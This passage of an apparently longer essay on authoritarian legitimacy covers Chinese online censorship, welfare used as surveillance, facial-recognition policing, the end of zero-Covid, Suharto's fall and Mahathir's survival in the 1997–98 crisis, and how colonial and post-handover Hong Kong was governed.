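Chinese social media is full of complaints about the government, and censors leave most of them up. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, found that censors target collective expression rather than criticism. During the first half of 2011, their software copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors reached them, then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. They collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed about 127,000. Censors had removed roughly 13 per cent,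 usually within a day.

Online discussion comes in bursts, when something happens and everyone writes about it. King and colleagues found 87 bursts and identified the event behind each one. For each burst they then calculated

*censorship magnitude = percentage deleted during the burst − percentage deleted at other times*

The magnitude is the percentage of posts on a topic that censors deleted during a surge of discussion minus the percentage they deleted on ordinary days. If they deleted 3 per cent of posts about food prices during a surge of anger and 4 per cent on ordinary days, it would be −1. The average was 27 points for events that had brought people together or might do so, such as protests and riots, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. Increases in food and electricity prices were both in the group that censors mostly left alone.

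During a burst of posts about a protest, censors deleted those that supported the government as well as those that attacked it. They also deleted non-political posts. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, a rumour spread through Zhejiang province that iodised salt protected people from radiation, and crowds rushed to buy it. Censors heavily censored posts about the rumour, probably because it was drawing crowds and no official had started it. They also removed local praise for Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported but who had a record of organising people.

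This is the best evidence that the state fears organisation more than criticism, but the data leave out what people never dared to write and what software blocked before it appeared. The posts also date from 2011, before Xi took power. In 2013 China's highest court ruled that people could go to prison for a false post that others had forwarded 500 times or viewed 5,000 times. Punishing reach fits the theory, but the rule also made criticism more dangerous for anyone with a large audience.

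Other researchers think that organisation explains only part of censorship. *Dilemma of Criticism* accepts that the evidence for the theory is strong but argues that the theory cannot explain all of the censors' decisions. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that some of the criticism King and colleagues found uncensored was about policies on which the government had asked for comments. If so, censors tolerate criticism more readily when officials have invited it, and a critic who raises an unwelcome subject alone may be treated more harshly. Criticism of Xi himself is dangerous. In 2020 Ren Zhiqiang, a retired property executive and Party member, circulated an essay that described a leader, clearly Xi, as a naked clown who insisted on being emperor. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for corruption.

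### Arrests, welfare and cameras

A Chinese sociologist estimated that the country had 180,000 "mass incidents", the official term for protests, riots and similar events, in 2010. Most were small, local protests over unpaid wages or seized land. Some scholars argue that the government benefits from these protests because they show where trouble is building. Officials often respond to wage protests by paying the workers and detaining one or two leaders, though not every protest leads to arrests.

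Police treat lasting organisations much more harshly, even when these support official goals. In March 2015 they detained five women who planned to hand out stickers on buses and trains against sexual harassment, which the government also opposes, and held them for more than a month. In 2018 they rounded up Marxist students who had gone to help factory workers form a union, although the students quoted Marx and Mao, as the Party's own textbooks do.

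The rule does not hold everywhere in China. In Xinjiang, in the far west, the authorities have detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017, many of whom had organised nothing and were held for praying, travelling or having relatives abroad. The government calls the camps training centres and says they prevented terrorism.

Welfare can also be a means of surveillance. In *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), Jennifer Pan, one of the three researchers behind the county experiment, studied Dibao, the poverty benefit that the invented man had asked for. She found that neighbourhood officials also give it to people whom the state considers a risk to order, such as released prisoners, even if they are not the neediest. Recipients have an income to lose, and they must accept regular visits and checks, so officials see them often.

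The practice is meant to keep order, but it harms a government that relies on results. Poor families who see a former prisoner receive money that they can't get conclude that the officials are unfair or incompetent, and Pan found that such refusals can themselves provoke unrest. The practice therefore damages the kind of reputation for competence that Singapore's mild coercion was meant to protect.

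According to official budget figures, Chinese governments at all levels spent about 1.4 trillion yuan on public security in 2022, about as much as on defence and more than two and a half times as much as in 2010. Total public spending grew even faster, so the share for public security fell from about 6.1 to 5.5 per cent, though commentators often cite the growth in security spending as a sign of a frightened regime. The 2022 figure comes to roughly $150 per person. American states and cities spent about $400 per person on police alone in 2021, though police wages are much lower in China. The Chinese figure includes ordinary police work, courts and prisons, which every state needs, but leaves out the censors whom internet companies employ, up to 1,000 at a single site. It therefore cannot show how much China spends on repression beyond ordinary policing.

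Technology may make repression cheaper. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied police use of facial recognition, software that identifies people from camera images, by matching local records of unrest to government purchases. They used 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Places that had unrest bought more facial recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the following quarter. Police forces that bought more facial recognition software then hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

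Showing that facial-recognition software reduces protest is harder, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might find the most cameras in the cities with the most unrest and suggest that cameras cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside police control. They estimated how much unrest normally increases in suitable weather and found that the increase was smaller in places that had already bought more facial recognition. Software bought by other parts of government made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing and not from wealth or technical skill.

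Beraja and colleagues take their record of unrest from news reports, so heavy surveillance might partly make protests harder to report. They also do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to such technology. Still, their finding bears on whether the Party needs repression. The same weather on the same kind of day produced fewer protests where the police had better surveillance tools, so good government performance was not the only thing preventing protests in those places.

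The police purchases also contributed to economic growth. Within two years of a first police contract in an area with unrest, a company had produced about 49 per cent more software products, including products for ordinary customers, and was three times as likely to start exporting. This makes it still harder to separate the Party's economic results from repression and the other means by which it stays in power.

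### The end of zero-Covid

Between 2020 and 2022 the Party staked its reputation on one easily understood result, stopping every Covid outbreak. Under its zero-Covid policy it imposed mass testing, compulsory quarantine and lockdowns, and it presented the outcome as proof that its system was better than democracy.

Repression worsened the government's early failure in handling the epidemic. At the end of December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about a dangerous new illness. Police made him sign a statement that he had spread false information. He caught the virus and died in February 2020, and many people expressed grief and anger on Chinese social media.

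The lockdown of Wuhan worked. By the summer of 2020 most Chinese people were living fairly normally while hospitals elsewhere filled up. China's economy grew by about 2 per cent that year, when nearly every other large economy shrank. By late 2022 China had reported a little over 5,000 deaths from Covid and the United States more than a million. China's count was certainly too low, but no plausible correction would close that gap. This record gave the government an unusually strong claim to rule by results.

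The Omicron variant then spread so easily that cities had to lock down more often and for longer. Shanghai confined most of its 25 million people for about two months in the spring of 2022, and some residents ran short of food. The economy grew by only 0.4 per cent in the second quarter, and in July one in five young people in the urban workforce was unemployed. In September a bus carrying people to quarantine in Guizhou province crashed at night, killing 27 of them.

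People complained through every channel they had. A six-minute video called *Voices of April* compiled recordings of Shanghai residents pleading for food, medicine or an ambulance. Many of the recordings had already circulated separately, but when huge numbers of people shared the video, censors tried to remove every copy. In May the Party's leaders told officials to fight any words or actions that doubted or denied the policy. Residents could still call a hotline about a missing vegetable delivery, but officials had no authority to consider whether the lockdown itself was a mistake.

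On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people by the official count. Parts of the city had been under Covid restrictions for more than three months, and many people believed that these had stopped residents from escaping, which officials denied. Crowds protested there the next night, and over the weekend protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and other cities, and to dozens of universities. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper to protest against censorship. Most demanded an end to lockdowns, but some in Shanghai shouted for Xi and the Party to step down. Protests in China usually concern one employer or one village, and the country had not seen protests like these in so many cities at once since 1989.

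The authorities responded with both policing and concessions. By Monday 28 November police filled the places where people had gathered, and in some cities they stopped passers-by to search their phones for foreign apps. The street protests mostly ended within days. Urumqi's government had already announced, the day after the first protest, that it would ease its restrictions. On 29 November a health official in Beijing told local governments to respond to the public's reasonable demands, and on 7 December the national government dropped most of the policy.

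In December police quietly began detaining people who had attended a vigil in Beijing, several of them young women working in publishing and other professions. One of them, an editor named Cao Zhixin, had recorded a video asking that they not be allowed to disappear. Prosecutors approved her arrest for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague offence that police often use against critics, and she was released on bail the following April. In January 2025, two years after the policy the protesters had opposed ended, a Shanghai court sentenced Chen Pinlin, who had made a documentary about the protests, to three and a half years in prison.

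Zero-Covid might have ended that winter even without the protests, because the government had other reasons to give it up. On 11 November, two weeks before the fire, it had published 20 measures that shortened quarantine and told local officials to be less heavy-handed. By the end of the month, infections were approaching 40,000 a day and testing could no longer find every case. Local governments were also running out of money to pay for the tests.

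The way zero-Covid ended suggests that the protests at least hastened its end. A government that had planned to reopen would have vaccinated the elderly first and avoided winter. Only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster, and hospitals had little time to prepare. EU officials said that Xi told the visiting president of the European Council on 1 December that the protesters were mainly students frustrated after three years of Covid. However, the virus may have escaped control and left the leaders no time, which would explain the haste equally well.

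The state seems to have been both responsive and coercive, giving way on the policy while punishing people for how they had demanded the change. In the county experiment, officials followed the same pattern on a small scale and were quicker to answer a man who hinted at joint action. Police had cleared the streets more than a week before the national reversal, so force ended the protests, and the reversal removed the reason to start again. It is not clear that either would have been enough alone. If the lockdowns had continued through the winter, the police would have faced new crowds, and if the police had stood aside in November, more people might have taken up the demand for Xi to go.

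The episode also partly shows what happens when a government stops delivering results. The Party's main achievement of three years became a burden and growth slumped, but the regime survived. Its elite did not split, since Xi had filled the leadership with his allies at a Party congress only a month before the protests. In Singapore's pandemic election, unhappy voters could vote against the PAP without confronting the police. Chinese citizens had no such vote, so their discontent grew unseen until they protested in the streets.

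Officials reported about 60,000 deaths in hospital in the first five weeks after reopening, while one study by outside researchers estimated nearly 1.9 million excess deaths among people over 30 within two months. In February 2023 the Party's leaders declared a "decisive victory" over the virus and called it a miracle in human history. The government has not published figures that would let anyone check the claim, and people who lost relatives that winter had no safe way to organise and ask for them. Fear distorts surveys, so they are a poor guide to whether the public believed the leaders. When Erin Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick hid each person's answer from the interviewer, support for the Party fell from above 90 per cent to below 70.

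That same month, thousands of pensioners gathered in Wuhan to protest against cuts to their medical benefits, which local governments had made partly because Covid testing had drained their funds. The protesters wanted their money back but did not call for anyone to step down.

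## Indonesia and Malaysia in the crisis of 1997–98

The crisis of 1997–98 was a much harder test for governments that claim legitimacy from results than zero-Covid, under which China's economy still grew by 3 per cent in 2022. The governments of Indonesia and Malaysia had taken credit for decades of growth, and in 1998 both economies shrank sharply. Suharto, Indonesia's president, resigned in May 1998. Mahathir Mohamad, Malaysia's prime minister, won an election in 1999 and stayed in office until he chose to retire in 2003.

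### Suharto's New Order

General Suharto took power after a failed coup in 1965. The army and its allies then killed half a million people or more, most of them for alleged links to the Communist Party. Suharto named his regime the New Order and promised development. From 1968 he called every cabinet a Development Cabinet, and in 1983 a loyal assembly gave him the title Father of Development. The record was impressive. *The IMF and the Indonesian Crisis* (Grenville 2004) puts growth at 7 per cent a year for three decades. The official poverty rate fell from about 60 per cent in 1970 to 11 per cent in 1996.

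The New Order also used elections, ideology, co-optation and repression. Its ideology was Pancasila, five principles that nationalist leaders drew up in 1945: belief in one God, humanity, national unity, democracy through deliberation, and social justice. Suharto put officials and students through courses in it, and a 1985 law required every social organisation, including Muslim ones, to adopt it as its founding principle. Few people objected to the principles themselves, but the government used them to condemn strikes and opposition as un-Indonesian.

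Indonesians voted in six elections between 1971 and 1997, and Golkar, the government's electoral organisation, won at least 62 per cent of the vote in each. Civil servants had to support Golkar. From 1973 the government allowed only two other parties and interfered in the choice of their leaders. An assembly, rather than voters, elected the president, and Suharto and the army controlled the appointment of more than half its members.

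Suharto mainly co-opted army officers and a small number of very rich Chinese Indonesian businessmen. Officers sat in parliament and ran companies, under a doctrine that gave the military a political role as well as a security one. In many years business supplied around half of the military's budget, according to *Capital Mobility and Coalitional Politics* (Pepinsky 2008). The businessmen, such as Liem Sioe Liong, whom Suharto had known since the 1950s, put up money for joint ventures, and their military partners provided land, plant and protection. The businessmen needed protection because many Indonesians resented the Chinese minority's wealth. The regime excluded workers from this arrangement and suppressed independent unions.

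### Malaysia's governing coalition

Malaysia's government also promised growth and a larger share of it for Malays, who were the largest ethnic group but poorer on average than Chinese Malaysians. After ethnic riots in 1969, it adopted the New Economic Policy, which gave Malays preference in university places, loans, jobs and share ownership. Its ideology centred on this preference and the idea that only a coalition of ethnic parties could keep the peace. The economy grew by about 9 per cent a year in the decade before the crisis.

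Malaysia's ruling coalition, Barisan Nasional, and its predecessor had won every general election since independence in 1957. As in Singapore, opponents could win seats but competed at a disadvantage. The leading party was the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), whose president was also prime minister. It gave contracts and licences to friendly businessmen, but its patronage also reached ordinary Malays, more than half of whom held shares in funds run by a state investment company by the 1990s. The government licensed newspapers and could detain people without trial, as it did with more than a hundred critics and activists in 1987, but it was much less violent than Suharto's government.

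### The shock

The crisis began in Thailand, which gave up its fixed exchange rate on 2 July 1997. Foreign lenders then reassessed Thailand's neighbours and withdrew their money, which pushed down those countries' currencies too. This was disastrous for companies that had borrowed in dollars but earned their income in local currency. An Indonesian company needed about 2.4 billion rupiah to repay a million-dollar debt before the crisis, and 10 billion once a dollar cost 10,000 rupiah.

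The output figures below come from Malesky (2010), the rupiah's fall from Grenville, and the bank and stock market figures from Pepinsky.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output, 1998 | −13% | −8% |
| Currency's fall against the dollar at its worst | about 80% | nearly 50% |
| Bad loans as a share of all bank loans, 1998 | over 40% | 20–25% |
| Stock market value as a share of GDP, 1995 | 19% | 227% |

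Indonesia suffered more by most measures, but Malaysia had much more money in its stock market, where share prices fell by 79 per cent.

### Indonesia, August 1997 to May 1998

The government let the rupiah float on 14 August. The central bank then raised its main interest rate from 10–12 per cent to more than 30 per cent to keep money in the country. Indebted companies complained to Suharto, the rate came down to about 20 per cent in September, and more money left.

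On 31 October the government agreed a loan programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. The next day the government closed 16 banks, three of them partly owned by Suharto's relatives. Within weeks one of Suharto's sons had moved his bank's business to another bank, and Suharto's half-brother had gone to court to save his own bank. Savers could not tell which banks would close next, and by the end of November two thirds of the country's banks had suffered runs.

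In early December Suharto, who was 76, fell ill and cancelled a trip to a regional summit. The rupiah was already sliding, and in January it passed 10,000 to the dollar. On 15 January he publicly signed a second IMF agreement, which would have ended his youngest son's car project and the monopolies held by his family and friends. According to the IMF's evaluation of its own role in the crisis, he reportedly told advisers in private that he would wage "a guerrilla war" against the IMF. The monopolies on cloves and plywood exports soon reappeared in other forms.

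In February Suharto proposed fixing the rupiah at 5,000 to the dollar when the market rate was about 9,000. Anyone with rupiah and connections could have bought dollars at little more than half the market price. Foreign governments objected and he dropped the plan. He also replaced the governor of the central bank. A new agency for rescuing banks lost its chairman on 23 February, four weeks after its creation, according to a timeline from the Centre for Public Impact.

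The assembly re-elected Suharto unopposed in March. His new cabinet included his eldest daughter and the plywood magnate Bob Hasan, a close friend. Between December and May, consumer prices rose 40 per cent and food prices 52 per cent. Students were protesting on campuses across the country.

On 4 May the government cut fuel and electricity subsidies, and the price of petrol rose by roughly 70 per cent. Riots broke out in Medan. On 12 May security forces shot dead four students at Trisakti University in Jakarta. Over the next three days crowds burned and looted much of the capital, attacking Chinese Indonesians' shops and the Suharto family's businesses. More than a thousand people died, many of them in burning shopping centres, and attackers raped dozens of women, most of them ethnic Chinese. The army was slow to respond. Rich Chinese Indonesians fled and took their money abroad.

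Suharto's allies then abandoned him. On 18 May Harmoko, the speaker of parliament and chairman of Golkar, asked him to resign, while students occupied the parliament building. On 20 May fourteen ministers refused to join a reshuffled cabinet. Suharto resigned the next morning, and his vice-president, B.J. Habibie, succeeded him. Indonesia held a free election in June 1999, in which Golkar came second with 22 per cent.

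### Malaysia, July 1997 to November 1999

Malaysia let its currency, the ringgit, float in July 1997. Mahathir blamed foreign speculators, the Western press and Jews. In September he told a meeting of the World Bank and IMF that currency trading was immoral, and the ringgit fell further. His deputy and finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, took a more orthodox line and announced in December that he would cut government spending by 18 per cent. Businessmen close to UMNO objected. Mahathir set up a council in his own office, run by a former finance minister with large business interests, to take over economic policy.

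The Malaysian government protected its supporters, rich and poor. The state oil company rescued a shipping firm owned mainly by Mahathir's eldest son. Pension money propped up share prices, so the two largest funds for Malay savers still paid out more than 10 per cent. The electricity company promised not to raise prices before the end of 1999.

On 1 September 1998 Malaysia's government restricted the movement of money out of the country, and the next day it fixed the ringgit at 3.80 to the dollar. These measures let it cut interest rates without losing money abroad. Mahathir also dismissed Anwar on 2 September, and UMNO expelled him. Anwar drew large crowds under the slogan *reformasi*, which Indonesia's protesters had used, until police arrested and beat him later that month. In April 1999 a court sentenced him to six years in prison for corruption. In 2000 he received another nine years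 for sodomy, a conviction that Malaysia's highest court overturned in 2004.

Malaysia's economy grew by about 6 per cent in 1999, and Mahathir called an election for 29 November. His coalition's share of the vote fell from 65 per cent in 1995 to about 57 per cent, but it won 148 of 193 seats and kept its two-thirds majority. About 680,000 people who had registered that year could not vote because the new electoral roll was not ready. UMNO's main Malay rival, the Islamic party PAS, went from 7 seats to 27.

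### Pepinsky's explanation

Pepinsky starts from a rule of economics. A government cannot fix its exchange rate, let money cross its borders freely and choose its own interest rate all at once. Suppose dollar deposits pay 5 per cent and savers expect the local currency to lose 20 per cent of its dollar value over the next year. Local deposits then match dollar ones only if

*(1 + local interest rate) × (1 − 0.20) = 1.05*

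which gives a rate of about 31 per cent. A rate that high ruins companies with debts, and a lower one sends money abroad. A government can escape the choice by stopping money from leaving.

Whether a government wants to impose capital controls depends on who supports it. People who hold their wealth in money want to be free to take it abroad, and will accept high interest rates. People who own factories, land or timber concessions can't move them, so they want cheap credit and a steady currency, even if that requires capital controls. Workers also want cheap credit, because it protects jobs.

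Suharto depended both on Chinese Indonesian financiers, whose wealth was mobile, and on military and indigenous businesses, whose wealth was fixed. He could not satisfy both, so interest rates went up and down and capital remained free to leave the country. Meanwhile, the central bank kept failing banks alive with loans that reached 14 per cent of GDP by mid-1998, and many of the banks' owners changed the money into dollars and sent it abroad. State auditors later judged that more than half of the loans had been misused, though they counted every breach of the rules as misuse. Mahathir depended on Malay businesses with fixed assets and on ordinary Malays. The owners of mobile wealth, mostly Chinese Malaysians, were outside his coalition, so he could impose capital controls at their expense.

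In both countries the division between mobile and fixed wealth largely followed ethnic lines, so the explanation could simply be ethnicity. Pepinsky counters with examples of ethnic Chinese businessmen whose wealth was fixed. Bob Hasan, whose wealth was in timber, stayed in Indonesia in May 1998 when most of the financiers fled. Chinese Malaysian tycoons with property and construction businesses stood by Mahathir.

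The article is about economic policy, and in a later book Pepinsky extends its argument to why Suharto fell and Mahathir survived. In a review of the book, Malesky thinks this account is better than explanations based on declining legitimacy, which cannot explain why Suharto fell in May 1998 in particular. But he doubts that business empires with interests in many industries divide so neatly into mobile and fixed capital. He also wonders why Anwar, who could see the same political situation as Mahathir, chose a policy with so few supporters.

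The theory explains the two economic policies well, including why Suharto put so much of the cost on the urban poor. It explains what followed less well. The financiers fled because of the riots, so their departure cannot have set off the revolt. In Malaysia the government's policies had favoured Malays, yet the voters who deserted it in 1999 were mainly Malay, and Chinese and Indian voters helped keep it in power. Incomes were recovering by then, but the treatment of Anwar had angered many Malays. George thinks calibrated coercion is meant to avoid this kind of outrage.

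### Rival explanations

Indonesia had a worse slump than Malaysia, which is the simplest alternative explanation, but politics deepened that slump. Grenville argues that when so much capital left, output had to fall steeply because the country could no longer pay for its imports. Much of that capital left because Indonesians had lost confidence in Suharto's government. Thailand's output fell by 11 per cent, closer to Indonesia's fall than to Malaysia's, but the country changed its prime minister and kept its democracy, as Huntington's argument about recessions would suggest.

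Suharto's age and the lack of an obvious successor probably mattered a good deal. The rupiah's worst collapse came in the weeks after his illness. The bank runs, a new crisis in South Korea and other problems came in the same weeks, so the timing is only suggestive. Mahathir was 72, not much younger, but businessmen who relied on him could expect UMNO to protect them once he left office. Those who relied on Suharto had his personal protection, which no successor had promised to continue.

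Malaysia refused IMF loans. Indonesia accepted them, and many critics blamed the IMF for imposing high interest rates there. According to the IMF's own evaluation, Indonesia did not keep rates high until March 1998, and until then inflation was well above them. The evaluation also describes serious mistakes by the IMF, which judged the banks on pre-crisis figures and forecast growth of 3 per cent for a year in which output fell by 13 per cent. Grenville, a former Australian central banker who had worked as a consultant for the IMF's evaluation office, blames mostly the Indonesian side but says the IMF badly underestimated how much capital would leave. Neither source is fully independent of the IMF. Still, South Korea and Thailand also took IMF loans, and both recovered in 1999 without a change of regime.

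Some of the reforms the IMF wanted created a political problem for Suharto because they would have abolished the monopolies with which he rewarded relatives and friends. The evaluation concludes that he could not let these reforms go far without undermining the basis of his regime. His method of co-optation had become an obstacle to restoring the economic results on which he based his claim to rule.

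### What Suharto's fall implies

Suharto had an official ideology, a governing party that always won elections, a wealthy elite that owed him its fortune, and an army that had killed on a huge scale to bring him to power. He still fell within a year of the start of the crisis, so these supports do not guarantee that a government will survive when it stops delivering results.

Elections, ideology, co-optation and repression had helped keep Suharto in power, along with economic results, but several of these tools failed because the money ran out. Business partners who had been loyal in good years moved their wealth abroad. The government also tried an ideological appeal in early 1998, the "Love the Rupiah" campaign, which asked patriotic citizens to give their savings to the central bank and collected less than 500,000 dollars. The elections had been so tightly managed that they gave no warning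 of the unrest. Golkar won 74 per cent of the vote in May 1997, its best result ever, a year before the riots.

Malaysia's elections were managed too, but they let angry voters punish the government without going onto the streets, and many did. That may be part of why the coalition survived. It is hard to be sure, because growth had returned before the vote and nobody knows how the coalition would have done during the slump.

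In South Korea in 1987, by contrast, the regime gave way even though the economy was growing by more than 10 per cent a year. Its ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, was a general who had seized power in 1979–80 and whose troops had killed hundreds of people in the city of Gwangju. In January 1987 police tortured a student to death and tried to hide it. In April Chun announced that an electoral college, which his party could control, would choose his successor. Huge demonstrations followed in June, and office workers joined the students. Chun considered using the army, but the United States warned him against it and Seoul was due to host the Olympics the next year. On 29 June his chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, accepted direct elections. The protesters had objected to how the country chose its president, which economic growth did not change, though growth may still have won votes for the government's side.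 Roh won the free election that December with 37 per cent, after the two main opposition leaders stood against each other.

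## Hong Kong, where growth came without an elected government

Like South Korea, Hong Kong had a booming economy in 1987. Its people had never elected their government, but it had seen no democracy protests on the scale of South Korea's. Britain took Hong Kong, on China's south coast, in 1841 and sent governors to run it until 1997, when it handed the territory to China. The colony had no elected legislators until 1985, when electoral colleges and professional groups chose some, and no directly elected ones until 1991. It had no ruling party and promoted little official ideology. From the early 1960s to 1997 its economy grew by more than 7 per cent a year on average, and income per head caught up with Britain's.

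With elections and ideology almost absent, colonial Hong Kong is the strongest candidate for a government whose results stood alone.

### The case for acceptance by results

The governor ruled through civil servants, and *From a British-Style Administrative State to a Chinese-Style Political State* (Wong, 2003) calls the colony a pure administrative state. Its officials could point to rising living standards. Real wages rose from 100 in 1964 to 184 in 1982, according to an index cited in *Political Culture and Policy Making in British Hong Kong, c. 1970-80* (Mok, 2019). In the 1970s the government made primary schooling free, expanded hospitals and welfare, and set out to house about 1.8 million people within ten years. People on the mainland risked their lives to get in, some by swimming.

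Residents also showed little interest in the Urban Council, the one body any of them could vote for, which looked after matters such as recreation and culture. Only people with certain incomes, education or professions could vote. By 1971 no more than 15 per cent of those eligible had registered, and only 27 per cent of registered voters turned out that year. Sociologists of the time concluded that most people were apathetic about politics and satisfied with things as they were. In Ambrose King's survey of Kwun Tong, a working-class industrial district, about half of respondents said they never followed public affairs.

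Mok thinks these scholars misread their evidence. The Urban Council had so little power that ignoring it was sensible, and people who worked very long hours had little time for the news. King asked whether the government or ordinary citizens were responsible for improving the district's living conditions. He concluded that the 63 per cent who were undecided were ignorant of policy or indifferent to it. But a resident could reasonably feel responsible for keeping the street clean and not for building flats.

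Mok finds much political activity outside the council, including campaigns to make Chinese an official language, punish corruption and stop a rise in telephone charges. Activists mostly used petitions and signature drives and seldom confronted the government directly. Her evidence rules out apathy but is compatible with performance legitimacy, because these campaigners wanted the government to do particular things better and rarely disputed its right to rule.

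### Absorbing politics

In *Administrative Absorption of Politics in Hong Kong*, first published in 1975, King started from Huntington's argument that fast-growing cities bring people into politics sooner than institutions can make room for them. Hong Kong had grown as fast as any, yet it had few riots. King argued that the colonial government had given potential leaders a place in the administration, so they had less need to organise outside it.

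Governors appointed wealthy Chinese businessmen and professionals to the Executive and Legislative Councils and to many advisory committees. Officials also sounded out business associations in private before announcing policies. The appointees received honours and a chance to be heard. The government learned early what influential people would object to, and it looked more legitimate because respected Chinese figures took part in its decisions. According to *Political Adaptation of Hong Kong Civil Servants*, the appointees were there "to serve rather than to oppose".

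This is co-optation, and Singapore's nominated members of Parliament are a later version of it. So the colonial government relied heavily on at least one of the other supports. The arrangement offered little to factory workers, whom the government began to take seriously only after they and others had rioted.

### The riots of 1967

In April 1966 a fare increase on the harbour ferry set off several nights of rioting. More unrest began on 6 May 1967 at an artificial flower factory, where the employer had cut bonuses and then dismissed 92 workers. The police used some violence to break up a protest there, and local communists took over the dispute. They were copying the Cultural Revolution, the mass campaign against supposed class enemies that Mao Zedong had launched on the mainland the year before.

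Yep's *The Hong Kong Riots of 1967* argues that the colonial government had helped the communists by doing so little for the poor. The communists' union federation ran schools, health services and cheap canteens for workers, and their newspapers printed 240,000 copies a day. For much of 1967 the communists organised strikes, demonstrations and bombings. Attackers burned a radio commentator, Lam Bun, in his car, and a bomb wrapped as a present killed an eight-year-old girl and her little brother. The police killed at least 22 of the 51 people who died.

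The government invoked emergency powers under a 1922 law. Police could search premises without a warrant, courts could sit behind closed doors, and the colonial secretary could detain people without trial. Officials suspended newspapers, closed a school and deported some of the leaders, and the courts convicted 1,936 people. *Cultural Revolution in Hong Kong* (2012) describes the powers to detain and deport as highly controversial, and describes how London later pressed the colony to release prisoners early to help relations with Beijing recover.

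Most residents seem to have taken the government's side during the riots. In *May Days In Hong Kong*, a review of a book of essays on the riots, Williams reports that one contributor reached this conclusion after studying public reactions. Williams was the colony's assistant defence secretary at the time, so he is hardly neutral, but a historian whom Yep quotes agrees. But people who are afraid of bombs will support whoever can stop them, so this is weak evidence of how residents saw the government in quieter years. Yep doubts that the crackdown would have achieved much if Mao had not been reining in radicals on the mainland at the same time.

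### Reform without elections

In 1968 the government created City District Officers, and by the end of 1969 there were ten. They answered enquiries, helped with family problems, organised festivals and reported what residents were saying. King saw this as absorption at street level, which the committees had never reached.

Murray MacLehose, who became governor in 1971, wrote that he had to "govern by consent" but "without the aid of the electoral system". He also wanted a modest ideology, writing that the colony could not ask for national loyalty and that civic pride might be a useful substitute. Officials ran secret opinion surveys called Town Talk and MOOD, which sorted views by class and age, and sent the results to the governor. The surveys served much the same purpose as the mainland's hotlines do now, except that residents did not know they were being consulted.

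MacLehose tackled corruption more boldly than any other grievance. In 1973 a senior police officer under investigation escaped to Britain, and crowds demonstrated. The following year the government set up the Independent Commission Against Corruption, outside the police. The commission arrested so many officers that policemen staged a protest against it in 1977, and MacLehose agreed to an amnesty for past offences. According to Zolima CityMag's *Sir Murray MacLehose, the Unexpected Father of Modern Hong Kong*, he resisted a fully elected legislature because he feared it would give a platform to China's Communists and their Nationalist rivals.

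MacLehose may get too much credit for the results. *Revisiting the Golden Era of MacLehose and the Dynamics of Social Reforms* argues that he was a reluctant reformer pushed by London. British officials had concluded after the riots that China would take Hong Kong back by 1997 at the latest, and a prosperous, contented colony would strengthen Britain's position in the negotiations. The colonial government delivered some of its best results because it had recently faced riots and expected to negotiate with Beijing, and it might have delivered less if it had felt safe.

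### Refugees and the neighbour they had left

In 1961 about half of Hong Kong's people had been born elsewhere, mostly on the mainland. Many had fled civil war, Communist rule or famine. Scholars of the period compared Hong Kong to a lifeboat that its passengers had strong reasons not to rock. The Foreign Correspondents' Club, Hong Kong, more critically describes the arrangement as sanctuary in return for very cheap labour.

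Fear of the mainland made the colonial government's record look better, because many people in Hong Kong compared their government with Mao's rather than with democracies. Residents also knew that independence was not on offer and that Beijing would take over if the British left. Some of what looks like acceptance of British rule may therefore have been a preference for one unelected government over another.

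Hong Kong's courts and fairly free press complicate the case further. People who trusted judges to treat them fairly had a reason to accept the government, and that reason had little to do with growth, elections, ideology, co-optation or repression.

Hong Kong held the first direct elections to its legislature in September 1991, two years after the killings around Tiananmen Square brought perhaps a million people onto its streets. Candidates who wanted faster democracy won 16 of the 18 directly elected seats. Fear of Beijing had helped to keep people quiet under the British, but with the handover approaching, it gave them a reason to want to elect their own legislators.

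### Protests after the handover

China promised to preserve Hong Kong's economic system and freedoms for fifty years. The Basic Law, the territory's constitution, made universal suffrage the "ultimate aim" for choosing its leader, the Chief Executive. Until then, a committee made up largely of business figures and Beijing's supporters would choose the Chief Executive. Half the seats in the legislature eventually went to functional constituencies, which represent professions and industries, so the groups that the British had appointed to committees now had guaranteed seats.

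On 1 July 2003 about half a million people marched against a national security bill. Results were also poor at the time, as unemployment was above 8 per cent and the SARS epidemic had just killed 299 people. The government withdrew the bill. In 2012 it also shelved a compulsory school course in "moral and national education" after crowds surrounded its headquarters, which suggests that the mainland's patriotic education had little appeal in Hong Kong.

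Protesters in 2014 wanted a free choice of Chief Executive. Beijing had ruled that people could elect the Chief Executive in 2017, but only from two or three candidates approved by a committee. Demonstrators occupied main roads for 79 days but won no concessions.

The largest protests began in June 2019 over a bill that would have allowed Hong Kong to send suspects to the mainland for trial. Organisers claimed that two million people marched on 16 June, while the police put the peak at 338,000. The government eventually withdrew the bill, but the protests turned violent and went on for months, and the police arrested thousands. In October the government used a 1922 emergency law to ban face masks. The protesters' five demands were withdrawal of the bill, an inquiry into the police, an amnesty, an end to officials calling the protests a "riot", and universal suffrage.

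### Did discontent follow results?

The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) has polled residents about their government since the handover. The table shows some of the results alongside economic growth. The figures up to 2019 come from the Hong Kong Institute of Asia-Pacific Studies' *Satisfaction with the HKSAR Government* (2023). The last figure comes from Chinascope (2025), which relayed a news report of what appears to be the same poll.

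| Survey | Satisfied with the government | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| September 1997 | 54.3% | 5.1% (1997) |
| July 1998 | 15.2% | −5.9% (1998) |
| November 2013 | 13.2% | 3.1% (2013) |
| November 2017 | 35.7% | 3.8% (2017) |
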